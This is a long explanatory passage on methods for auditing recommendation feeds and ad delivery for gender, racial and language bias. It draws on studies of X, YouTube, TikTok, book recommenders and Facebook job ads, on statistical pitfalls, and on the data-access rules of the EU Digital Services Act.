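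The researchers planned to run 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona. All 80 would have the same instructions, but they would be split into four groups of 20 with different profiles. One group would show the persona's own details. The other groups would each change one detail: the birth date, the name (which suggested a gender) or the state from which the account appeared to connect. The researchers did not vary race.

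The accounts were scheduled to open X eight times a day from 5 to 28 November 2024. Half the sessions used the ranked For You feed, and half used Following, which shows posts by accounts the user follows, newest first. GPT-4o chose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. It read the replies to 57 percent of posts, probably far more than most people do, and followed only 13 authors in about 243,000 decisions.

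The quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. Here it is:

effect = E[Y | C = k, π] − E[Y | C = 0, π]

E is an average, and Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts. The profile shows the persona's own details when C = 0 and one changed detail when C = k. The persona's instructions, π, are the same in both groups. If GPT-4o likes too many posts of some kind, it does so in both groups, so much of that error should cancel out.

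The agent's instructions are fixed, but each account builds up its own history. If X showed more angry posts to an apparently older account on the first day, the agent would react to them, and those reactions might change what the feed showed next. The estimated effect includes these later consequences.

Verification problems stopped many accounts from starting, so only 826 ran, or about 15 in each group instead of 20. All the accounts were new, and X may treat a new user's profile differently from that of someone with a long history. X could only have inferred gender from the name, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

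### The amplification ratio

To compare the two feeds, Morosini and colleagues used the amplification ratio, which Ferenc Huszár and colleagues had introduced for an experiment inside Twitter. In the version used for the X audit, zero means that the feeds contain equal shares of some kind of post:

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

Toxic posts made up 3.9 percent of the Following feed. Their amplification was 39.2 percent, so they made up about 5.4 percent of For You (3.9 × 1.392). Someone reading 1,000 posts would see about 54 toxic ones in For You instead of 39 in Following, though the For You number could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 66.

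Ratios can make changes in rare content look large. Political posts were amplified by only 14.2 percent, but their share rose from 38.0 to 43.4 percent, which changed what people saw more than higher ratios for rarer content did.

The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. For You includes posts by accounts the user doesn't follow, so the difference may come partly from a different pool of posts. The toxicity scores came from Detoxify, a tool by the developer of toxic-bert. If Detoxify also overrates the toxicity of posts in African American English, and For You contained more of those posts, some of the apparent rise in toxicity could be an error.

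### Average effects and multiple testing

To test the displayed traits, Morosini and colleagues subtracted the share in Following from the share in For You and called the difference "lift". A daily ratio would not have worked because many accounts saw no toxic posts in Following on a given day.

The traits made little difference on average across all personas. Of the 18 estimates, covering three traits and six kinds of content, two were significant at the 5 percent level. An earlier birth date raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.031), and a more urban state lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points (p = 0.024). Displayed gender had no significant effect on any kind of content.

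Even if no trait had any effect, 18 tests at the 5 percent level would produce about one significant result on average, and two or more about 23 percent of the time if the tests were independent. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. The limits for these two results were 0.0028 and 0.0056, and neither p-value was low enough to meet its limit.

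A non-significant result does not rule out an effect. Political posts' share of For You was about five points higher than their share of Following, and a man's name could have increased that difference by as much as 3.25 points, which is substantial by comparison.

Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. When the researchers estimated each persona separately, they had 252 results (14 personas × 3 traits × 6 kinds of content). Of these, 26 were significant, about twice the 12.6 expected by chance. For each of the six kinds of content, they also rejected the hypothesis that all 42 effects were zero, even after correction. They concluded that X's response to a displayed trait depends on the rest of the user's profile and behaviour.

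If chance produced the expected 12 or 13 significant results, about half of the 26 are false alarms, and we can't tell from the count which ones. The study therefore gives some evidence that X treated certain users differently, but not enough to reliably identify them. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory.

The count of 26 is also less informative than it looks because the tests are not independent. All three comparisons for a persona use the same baseline group, so one unusual baseline group could produce several significant results. The same post can also count as political, polarising and toxic. The joint tests allow for the shared baseline, but with groups of about 15 accounts, standard errors tend to be slightly too small, which makes false positives more common.

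Randomly shuffling the displayed details among accounts with the same persona would show how many significant results appear by chance. Ibrahim and Girmay used a similar check on their TikTok data. The X audit also includes a small, accidental test of this kind. One persona's old and new locations were both in California, and the researchers controlled the connection only at state level, so its six location effects should be close to zero.

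X replaced its ranking model in January 2026, so these results describe an earlier feed.

### Letting families choose the question

The X audit measured outcomes that were standard in earlier audits, such as toxicity and political slant. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) began with Kyrgyz parents' fear that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz, which no standard audit covered. Members of the team had encountered this fear in earlier research, when they spent about eight months with 15 families in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian.

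The research questions came out of conversations among the researchers, their Kyrgyz assistants and the families. Parents also wanted to know what they could do. One family had blocked popular Russian bloggers, and the children then watched almost everything in English.

The researchers ran scripted accounts on computers in Kyrgyzstan. New accounts in Bishkek got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones on the YouTube homepage. The result was similar in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian. Other accounts watched ten videos of one kind and then browsed for eight steps. Their recommendations stayed mostly Russian after Russian children's videos and mostly Kyrgyz after Kyrgyz videos for adults. But accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos were getting more English and wordless videos than Kyrgyz ones by the eighth step.

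When an account watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults before the Kyrgyz children's videos, as might happen on a shared device, Kyrgyz remained more common than Russian or English throughout the browsing. Translating a child's search into Kyrgyz also brought up more Kyrgyz videos.

This design is almost the reverse of the X audit's, because the accounts watched different videos and none declared an age or ethnicity. The results cannot show whether YouTube would treat a Kyrgyz child differently from a Russian child who watched the same videos. They do show what YouTube recommends to a child who likes Kyrgyz cartoons, which is the parents' more practical question.

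Escher and colleagues argue that a shortage of Kyrgyz videos cannot explain the drift, since two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours for children. They accept that YouTube might still recommend Russian and English videos more because more people watch them or because there are more of them, but they don't think this would justify the result.

Audit questions chosen for one place may not suit another. When the team repeated the audit in Algeria, they expected to find many French videos, but YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They could not interpret this without knowing what worried people there. Starting from a community's suspicion is a good way to find harms outsiders would miss, but it cannot show how common those harms are across platforms or countries.

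### Labelling people and posts

Auditors often need to know the race or gender of the people in a feed. They can ask people to describe themselves, judge from names and pictures, or use software to guess. Self-description is best for showing which authors lose exposure, but perceived identity may be more useful for showing who viewers think they are seeing.

Ethnic categories also have to fit the place being studied. For *Empire Amplifier*, a Kyrgyz researcher chose five: Kyrgyz, other Central Asian, from the Caucasus, Slavic, and other. Dividing people into white and non-white would have put Kyrgyz people in the same category as other Central Asians. Kyrgyz assistants judged that Kyrgyz people appeared in only 2.7 percent of the 4,424 Russian-language videos.

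Two assistants also labelled the languages in each of 10,741 videos, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, particularly for ethnicity, because two people can share a mistaken idea of what a group looks like.

Language models can label far more posts than people can, but researchers have to check the models' accuracy on realistic examples. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, GPT-4.1 correctly identified a video's viewpoint 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the topic. The test videos came from searches such as "proof earth is flat", and videos that turn up in a feed are probably harder to classify.

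Even modest errors can distort a comparison. In a hypothetical audit, Black authors write 10 percent of posts in a chronological feed and 7 percent in a ranked one. The labeller misses 20 percent of Black authors and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others as Black. The measured shares are then 12.5 and 10.25 percent, so a true drop of 30 percent looks like one of 18 percent. If the auditors know the error rates, they can recover the true share:

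true share = (measured share − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

Labelling errors that differ between feeds can make the feeds' shares of Black authors look different when they are the same. If the ranked feed favours authors with clear photographs, the labeller might miss only 10 percent of Black authors there. Two feeds that each have a true share of 10 percent would then appear to have 12.5 and 13.5 percent.

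### A protocol for testing one feed

An auditor might want to know whether a video app shows more clips about appearance, such as make-up and dieting, to accounts that present as women than to accounts that present as men and behave the same way. A sound test could proceed as follows:

1. Agree on the question with the people it concerns, and decide how small a difference would still matter to them. In this example, it is 3 percentage points.
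2. Write several personas, and randomly assign a woman's or a man's profile to accounts with the same instructions. Run both versions at the same times, from the same region and on the same kind of device.
3. Check that the platform has registered the difference, for instance on a settings page that lists what it has inferred about the user. Otherwise, finding no effect may mean only that the platform never noticed the name.
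4. Run a small pilot to see how much accounts with identical profiles and instructions differ by chance, and use the result to set the sample size.
5. Publish the main outcome, the analysis and the end date before collecting the data.
6. Have two people label the clips without telling them which accounts saw them. Check any labelling software against a sample from the same feeds.
7. Report the difference with its margin of error, every outcome tested, the number of accounts lost and the dates. Publish the result even if it shows no difference.

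For a comparison of two equal groups at the 5 percent level, this formula gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size:

accounts per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation between accounts / smallest difference that matters)²

The sample size in the formula is the number of accounts, however many clips each one is shown. If the standard deviation in the pilot is 6 points, the auditor needs 63 accounts per group to detect a difference of 3 points and 252 per group to detect a difference of 1.5 points.

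Testing three main outcomes instead of one raises the number of accounts needed per group from 63 to 84, if the auditor divides the 5 percent significance threshold by three (the Bonferroni correction). Some accounts will also fail. The X audit lost 26 percent of its planned accounts before they started, and at that rate the auditor should plan for 114 per group to end up with 84.

These numbers are enough to detect an average effect across personas. To test each persona separately, the auditor would need that many accounts for every persona. With groups of about 15, as in the X audit, the auditor in this example could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

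### Audits and data access under European law

Outside tests cannot show which information a ranking model used. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators, auditors and some researchers a right to more information. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 10 percent of the EU's population each month, including Facebook, TikTok, X, LinkedIn and, since August 2026, Reddit.

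Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to human rights. They must undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. They can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

Auditors could use the unprofiled feed as a comparison. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to stop collecting and processing data to profile a user while that feed is on. If platforms comply, a test account's activity in the unprofiled feed should not affect its profiled feed. But an unprofiled feed could rank posts by general popularity instead of by date, which would give auditors a different baseline from a chronological feed.

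The official audits have so far revealed little about how feeds behave. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first reports, from late 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firms EY and KPMG had used a standard adapted from financial auditing, which relies on methods such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These checks describe a system at one moment, but a feed's model keeps changing.

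Auditors also applied the same rules differently. EY said it had validated how YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures. Its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. KPMG admitted it could not establish whether changing TikTok's settings had properly altered recommendations throughout the period. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar gaps in the evidence.

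The law also forbids platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people on sensitive traits such as religion or sexual orientation. KPMG tested whether TikTok's system blocked forbidden keywords. This test would not catch an advertiser or model that reached the same people through a proxy for the trait.

Solarova and colleagues recommend testing with simulated users, which two of them also did in the 2026 TikTok audit. The group read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may contain better tests. The provisions they examined cover user controls, minors and advertising, and do not require auditors to test whether a feed's ranking disadvantages a race or gender.

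They also warn that auditors may depend too much on the companies they audit. Auditors still sometimes criticize those companies. In the latest round, Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for not checking every user's age and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe this case in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* and have made the reports searchable. They traced guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams through the reports of 12 services. They caution that the documents do not establish whether companies are keeping users safe.

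Researchers have lost some of their older sources of data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that X ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act offers two replacements, one for public data and one for data that only the platform holds. The second could be especially useful for studying bias, because researchers have asked for it to include platforms' own experiments.

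Access to platform data has been slow. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. According to these notes, platforms disagree about what counts as public data and handle requests very differently. For non-public data, researchers need an academic post, no commercial interests, strict data security and a separate application for each platform. Ireland's regulator decides most cases because most large platforms have their European base there. By 16 September 2026, regulators had approved no requests for non-public data.

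Researchers outside the EU may apply for data access, but only to study systemic risk within the EU, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. An audit of what YouTube recommends to children in Kyrgyzstan would presumably not qualify.

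## Whether ranking adds to the bias users bring

A system that learns from people's behaviour can reduce, pass on or enlarge the skew that their habits and prejudices bring to a feed. If readers seldom choose books by women, a site that recommends those books equally seldom only reproduces the readers' skew, but if it recommends them even less often, part of the skew comes from the software.

Researchers can tell these results apart with a subtraction:

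change = group's share of recommendations − group's share of users' own choices

Suppose women wrote 40 percent of the books that a site's readers chose. If women wrote 45 percent of the recommended books, the change is +5 points, and the recommender has reduced the skew towards men. A change of zero means the recommender kept the skew the same, and −5 points means it made the skew larger. The amplification ratio in the X audit cannot show whether ranking adds to users' bias because it compares a ranked feed with a chronological one, not with what people choose.

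Because of the double penalty, even a feed that only passes on a skew can make the next round of choices more skewed.

Ranking can also make every reader's list more lopsided than their own choices without changing the average. Suppose books by women make up 20 percent of what half of the readers choose and 80 percent of what the other half choose. If a system recommends 11 percent to the first half and 89 percent to the second, the average is still 50 percent.

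### Books by women

The most detailed test of this kind used book ratings. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2018) took records from Amazon and the reading sites BookCrossing and Goodreads, and matched authors with the genders recorded in library catalogues. The figures here come from the revised draft of August 2019, which a journal version replaced in 2021.

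They sampled 1,000 readers from each site and used four collaborative-filtering methods to recommend 50 books to each reader. One method looked for similar readers and one for similar books. The other two used embeddings, one trained to reproduce people's choices and the other to rank chosen books above others. The top row below shows the average share of women among the authors each reader had chosen, excluding authors of unknown gender. The other rows show the change in percentage points.

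| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' own choices | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Similar readers | +0.7 | −1.7 | −2.6 |
| Similar books | −2.9 | +4.4 | +4.3 |
| Embeddings, reproducing choices | +0.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Embeddings, ordering books | −1.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 |

With 1,000 readers per site, changes of less than about two points could easily be due to chance. Only four of the twelve changes are larger, two in each direction. The method based on similar books increased the skew on Amazon and reduced it on the other two sites, so the effect depends on the data as well as the method.

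The share of books by women fell more when the methods learned from the scores readers gave than when they learned from which books readers had picked. Using Goodreads scores, the method based on similar readers recommended a share of books by women 8.9 percentage points lower than the share readers had chosen. But that version was also extremely bad at predicting what people would read, so a working site would have had little reason to use it.

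Popularity did not always favour men. Recommending Amazon's most popular books to everyone would have given women authors 48.6 percent of the recommendations, 9.2 percentage points more than their share of the books readers chose themselves. The popularity loop widens any existing lead, but men had almost no lead among Amazon's bestsellers.

To see what happened to individual readers, Ekstrand and Kluver fitted a line for each method:

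log-odds of women's share in recommendations = b + s × (log-odds of women's share in choices)

If b is zero and s is 1, every reader gets the balance they chose. If b stays at zero but s is 0.5, a reader who chose 20 percent women gets 33 percent. If s is 1.5, that reader gets 11 percent, as in the lopsided example above. For most methods that learned from choices, s was above 0.5, so the recommendations followed each reader's leaning fairly closely. The methods that learned from scores followed it much less, and recommended more men than women to readers whose choices were evenly balanced.

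The paper reports that every recommender's lists varied less from reader to reader than the readers' choices did, although its Goodreads figures include an exception. The embeddings trained to order books barely changed the average there, but their lists had a standard deviation of 32 points, compared with 27 for readers' choices. Some readers may therefore have received lists more lopsided than their own choices, though chance also adds variation when a list contains few authors of known gender.

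Whether any of this counts as bias depends on the baseline. Women wrote only 22.7 percent of the books with known author gender in the Library of Congress, so nearly every method gave women a far larger share of places than they have in the catalogue. The researchers decline to say what the right share would be. They also could not identify the author's gender for about 71 percent of the Amazon books and 65 percent of those on Goodreads. Readers on both sites may have found some of their books through recommendations, in which case the software had already influenced some of the choices treated as their own.

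### Musicians and their listeners

Results for music are also mixed. *Fair Community Detection and Structure Learning in Heterogeneous Graphical Models* (2021) compared users' preferences for male and female artists with what standard methods recommended, using listening histories collected in 2008 from about 360,000 users of the music service Last.fm. It concluded that common collaborative-filtering methods can either increase or decrease gender bias towards artists.

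Recommenders can also affect groups of listeners differently. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) compared the popularity of the music in Last.fm users' histories with that of the music recommended to them. Most of the methods tested intensified popularity bias for women. In the simulation with film ratings, women's records also changed more than men's.

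All of these studies ran recommenders on old records. Nobody saw the recommended lists, so the results cannot show how people would have responded to them. The recommendation methods are also much simpler than those in current feeds.

### Cars, make-up and political videos on YouTube

The 2026 audit of YouTube by Tan and colleagues tested a working system with 160 automated accounts, half "male-coded" and half "female-coded", and recorded 509,336 recommendations. The male-coded accounts watched videos about cars, sports and gaming. The female-coded ones watched videos in YouTube's "Howto & Style" and "People & Blogs" categories. Each account began with ten videos and then made 150 choices from its recommendations. In both groups, 80 percent of clicks went to the assigned interests and 20 percent to news and politics.

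Over the last 50 steps, political videos made up 17.2 percent of recommendations for female-coded accounts and 13.4 percent for male-coded ones. The difference is 3.8 points, with a margin of error of nearly three points. Tan and colleagues call the difference "relatively modest".

Both groups clicked on politics equally often, so their choices alone cannot explain the gap. Subtracting the 20 percent of clicks that went to politics from the share of recommendations that were political gives −2.8 points for female-coded accounts and −6.6 for male-coded ones, which suggests that YouTube reduced the share of politics for both. But about a third of all recommendations belonged to neither politics nor the assigned interests, which lowers both shares. Without those videos, politics made up about 26 percent of recommendations to female-coded accounts and 20 percent to male-coded ones. By that count,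 YouTube recommended politics to male-coded accounts about as often as they clicked on it, and to female-coded accounts more often. The sign of the difference can therefore depend on which recommendations are counted.

Male-coded and female-coded accounts differed more in the kind of political videos they were recommended than in the amount. Law and crime made up 17.8 percent of the political videos recommended to male-coded accounts and 9.4 percent of those recommended to female-coded accounts. For defence, the shares were 24.5 and 17.3 percent. The law and crime difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 21 topics, but the defence difference would not.

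The audit shows how YouTube responded to stereotyped interests, but it does not show that YouTube responded to gender. The researchers coded gender entirely through interests, so a woman who watched car repairs would count as male. Videos in "People & Blogs" may simply share more viewers with political videos than football videos do.

Interests can still act as a proxy for gender. If 70 percent of women and 30 percent of men had the female-coded interests, and YouTube treated real users like these accounts, women would get about 16.1 percent political videos and men 14.5 percent. The gap would be 1.5 points, compared with 3.8 between the accounts, because many people do not fit the stereotype. It is unclear which group would be worse off, since some people want more politics in their feeds and others want less.

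### Misogynistic videos in boys' feeds

Tests of feeds for teenagers have reported much larger effects, but used far fewer accounts. *Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024) studied what TikTok and YouTube Shorts recommend to boys and young men, focusing on the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups and influencers.

The researchers, two of them at Dublin City University, used ten blank smartphones with one account each. They gave four accounts typical male interests, such as football and gaming, used four to search for manosphere material, and kept two as controls. Each of the eight non-control accounts went through eight rounds of 50 videos. Between rounds, the researchers searched for a set term and watched and liked the top five results. They also watched and liked any recommended video they considered problematic, and skipped the others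 after a few seconds.

"Toxic" covered several kinds of video, including those that promoted dominance and emotional toughness in men, attacked women or feminism, or spread right-wing or conspiracy material. The table below shows the share of toxic videos in each round for the four accounts with typical male interests. The last column estimates their share of everything the account had liked by the end, assuming that the researchers liked every toxic video, as their rules required, and that none of the search results they liked was toxic.

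| Account | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Share of likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, aged 16 | 0% | 38% | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| TikTok, aged 18 | 0% | 16% | 46% | 64% | 76% |
| YouTube Shorts, aged 16 | 0% | 8% | 76% | 60% | 81% |
| YouTube Shorts, aged 18 | 6% | 56% | 98% | 72% | 88% |

Only one account ended with a larger share of toxic content in its feed than among its likes. The platforms mostly gave the accounts more of the kind of content they had liked. This comparison is partly circular, because the accounts could like only what the feed or a search had shown them.

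The sharpest rise, from 8 to 76 percent, came after the researchers searched for "hot girls" and liked five results. They had also just liked the toxic videos in round 4, so it is unclear which action caused the rise. A boy who watched the football and scrolled past the rest might have had a very different feed.

The first round is better evidence of what the platforms recommend unprompted, because it came before any search. Across the eight accounts with assigned interests, 14 of the first 400 videos (3.5 percent) were toxic. Thirteen of the 14 appeared on two YouTube accounts, both registered to 18-year-olds, and the researchers' likes may have led to some of these recommendations. In the summary of *Recommending Toxicity*, toxic videos reached 76 percent on TikTok and 78 percent on YouTube Shorts by the last round, but the figures for individual accounts average 71.5 and 74.5 percent.

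The influencer Andrew Tate appeared most often in the toxic videos, with 582 appearances on YouTube Shorts. His own accounts were inactive, and most influencer clips were reposts by other users. Suspending an influencer's account therefore doesn't remove the person from feeds.

Baker and colleagues cite another 2024 study by Regehr and colleagues at University College London, which found that misogynistic content in TikTok's For You feed increased fourfold over five days. TikTok replied that the method "does not reflect how real people experience TikTok", according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media algorithms ‘amplifying misogynistic content’*. The company added that it had long prohibited misogyny and that it had itself detected 93 percent of the content it removed for breaking its rules on hate. That percentage covers only content TikTok removed, so it does not show how much the company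 missed. The objection about realism is stronger, at least against the Dublin test, because few boys like every misogynistic video they see and almost nothing else.

### What six accounts can establish

A newer test avoided some of that problem. In 2026, researchers for the charity Plan International UK created six TikTok accounts for fictional boys and girls aged 13 to 16 and used them for up to 20 minutes a day over five days. The charity's *Tackling online harm* says they engaged only with videos that matched each child's interests, such as football or dance, and never with harmful ones.

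Hits Radio's *Online feeds telling young people ‘how they should look and behave’* reports on feeds that became "clearly gendered" within 20 minutes. Girls' accounts got videos about beauty and luxury, while boys' accounts got misogynistic videos and videos that glorified wealth and physical strength. One supposed 13-year-old girl liked music, dance and drama, but her feed began to show content about sadness, and then about suicide, self-harm and substance abuse.

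Plan International UK's *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026) reports that researchers flagged self-harm and suicide content to TikTok, which decided each time that it did not break the rules. Hits Radio asked TikTok for comment but published no reply.

One account is enough to prove that TikTok can show a child such videos without the child looking for them, but six are too few to show how often this happens. Even if all six had seen a given kind of video and were a random sample of children's accounts, the true share of accounts that see it could be as low as about 61 percent. They were not a random sample, because the researchers wrote the personas.

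Six accounts are also too few for a convincing comparison of boys and girls. Suppose three accounts posed as girls and three as boys, and every girl's account got more beauty videos than every boy's. Six accounts can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those would separate the accounts this completely, one in each direction. Chance alone would therefore produce so clear a result 10 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. More accounts would solve this, but separating gender from interests would also require some girls' accounts that liked football and some boys' accounts that liked dance.

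The charity also surveyed 1,440 children aged 7 to 17. Seventy percent of girls and 67 percent of boys said they regularly saw messages online about how they should look or behave, or which careers and interests they should pursue. The question covered everything online, so the survey doesn't measure how many of these messages came from recommendations.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* describes an American test that used TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. One account was shown harmful videos about "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of better looks, sometimes by extreme means, within eight minutes. When researchers then simulated the boys' growing anxiety about their bodies, recommendations about suicide and self-harm increased 19-fold. As in Dublin, the large rise followed a change in the accounts' behaviour.

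### When recommendations were milder than users' choices

The strongest evidence that a feed can reduce a skew comes from a study of political partisanship on YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Most of these histories were heavy in far-right videos, and the rest were centrist.

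For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose only from recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's first 30, and one picked at random from the homepage's first 15. The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and compared the paths:

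preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended path

This measure reverses the sign of the earlier subtraction, so a positive gap means the recommendations were milder than the person's choices. All three rules produced positive gaps. In the regression, the baseline gap was 0.016 for random sidebar videos, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage, or about 0.2 to 0.6 of a standard deviation in partisanship. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos.

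In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 views, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

These results are compatible with the Dublin ones. The Dublin accounts kept engaging with toxic videos, and their feeds filled with them. The accounts run by Hosseinmardi and colleagues stopped deliberately choosing partisan videos, and their viewing became milder. Both results fit a system that closely follows recent behaviour and otherwise gradually returns to recommending what most people watch.

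The study cannot show what people would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing, because their real viewing already included videos found through recommendations. It covered only desktop viewing after YouTube's 2019 changes to recommend less borderline content and harmful misinformation. The researchers ran the accounts in early 2023 and fit months of viewing into two or three days. Feeds of short videos on phones, which teenagers use heavily, may respond differently.

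The finding applies only partly to prejudice. It is evidence against the idea that feeds generally push people towards more extreme material than they would choose, so it is relevant to prejudiced videos that are politically extreme, but many are not. A clip telling boys that real men never cry may have no party politics in it, and a channel with a moderate political score can still demean women. The study also did not examine who made the videos, so YouTube could have moderated people's politics while giving women or Black creators less exposure than viewers' choices would justify.

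The experiment's method would apply to prejudice and stereotype better than its result would. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a score for demeaning portrayals, or with the share of videos by creators from a particular group. They would have to score each video separately, because a score for the whole channel would miss an occasional misogynistic joke on a fitness channel.

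## Job and housing advertisements in feeds, and discrimination law

Researchers can test advertisements more strictly than ordinary posts because an advertiser chooses the content, audience and budget, and gets a report on who saw the advertisement. On Facebook, this report includes viewers' gender and region. Two advertisements that run at the same time with the same audience and budget compete with the same advertisers for the same users. If one reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the difference must come from the advertisements' content and how the platform responds to it.

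Many countries forbid discrimination in job and housing advertisements. At first, critics worried mainly about advertisers who deliberately excluded a group, which ProPublica journalists showed in 2016 was possible on Facebook. Later tests examined delivery, the platform's choice of who in the advertiser's audience sees an advertisement.

### Same audience, different viewers

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to test whether ad delivery alone could skew an audience. They first varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 percent of viewers at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones, which is consistent with the higher price of showing ads to women.

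The researchers then kept the budget fixed and changed the content. When the advertisements contained only a link, the audience was 48 percent male for a bodybuilding site and 40 percent male for a cosmetics site. With pictures and text added, the bodybuilding advertisement reached over 75 percent men and the cosmetics one over 90 percent women. The pictures accounted for most of the change. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the gender split reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates stayed much the same.

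This suggested that Facebook was analyzing the pictures automatically, before anyone clicked. To check, the researchers took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98 percent transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the picture in the file. When the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the United States, men made up about 58 percent of viewers for the masculine pictures and 44 percent for the feminine ones. The invisible copies produced nearly the same gap as the visible pictures.

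Viewers could not have caused that gap by reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would respond. Users may still be the original source of the gap, because the software could have learned from earlier clicks that men respond to pictures of weights.

For the main test, Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job to the same target audience, with five different pictures for each job. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they built the audience from North Carolina voter records. They took white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated race. Viewers of the advertisements for lumber jobs were 90 percent male and 72 percent white. For janitor jobs, viewers were over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Viewers were 85 percent female for supermarket cashier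 jobs and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs.

A single percentage can mislead, so the evidence of skew is the difference between advertisements. In a similar test with housing advertisements, Black users made up 51 percent of the audience for cheap houses and about 73 percent for luxury rentals. But the audience for a generic advertisement that linked to Google was also about 72 percent Black. The 75 percent for taxi jobs may therefore be close to what any advertisement would have got, while the 28 percent for lumber jobs is far below it.

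The researchers asked Facebook to optimize the advertisements' delivery for clicks, as many advertisers do. They caution that other advertisements for the same jobs might reach different audiences.

### Comparing jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could defend such results by saying that more men than women are qualified to fell trees. American law allows employers to look for qualified people, so a skew that reflected only qualifications might be lawful. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by advertising pairs of jobs. The jobs in each pair required similar qualifications, but their employers or industries had different proportions of women.

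| Job | First employer | Women's share | Second employer | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | 2% of drivers | Instacart | Over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | 19% of all staff | Netflix | 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | 17.9% at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers | 62% at jewellers |

Someone qualified to deliver pizza is generally qualified to deliver groceries. If a platform chose audiences based only on qualifications, advertisements for the two jobs should reach about the same proportion of women. If it had learned who usually does each job, the grocery advertisement should reach a higher proportion of women.

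The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using neutral wording and pictures and repeating the test with three audiences. When the campaigns asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, the second advertisement reached a larger proportion of women in all nine comparisons. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still statistically significant, so advertisers' requests for likely applicants do not explain all of the skew.

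On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant gap. The ninth just passed the significance threshold, and nine tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 37 percent of the time. The paper calls the direction of that gap surprising, but it says more women saw the jeweller's advertisement, which is what the researchers had predicted.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of fairness than it first appears. In one comparison of advertisements for driving jobs, women made up 49.2 percent of viewers for Domino's and 54.5 percent for Instacart. The margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 points, so the true gap could have been nearly 12 points. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, which LinkedIn's privacy rules hid for 31 to 44 percent of impressions. The result also covers only advertisements on LinkedIn,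 so it cannot settle the dispute over women's posts.

Pairing jobs does not remove differences in interest. Women may be more willing than men to work for a jeweller, and a system that predicted applications accurately would then show them the jeweller's advertisement more often. Sceptics would say the system is serving people's preferences. Imana and colleagues reply that such a preference is not a qualification, and that the law may forbid a platform to act on it even if that brings in more applications.

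### Newer tests

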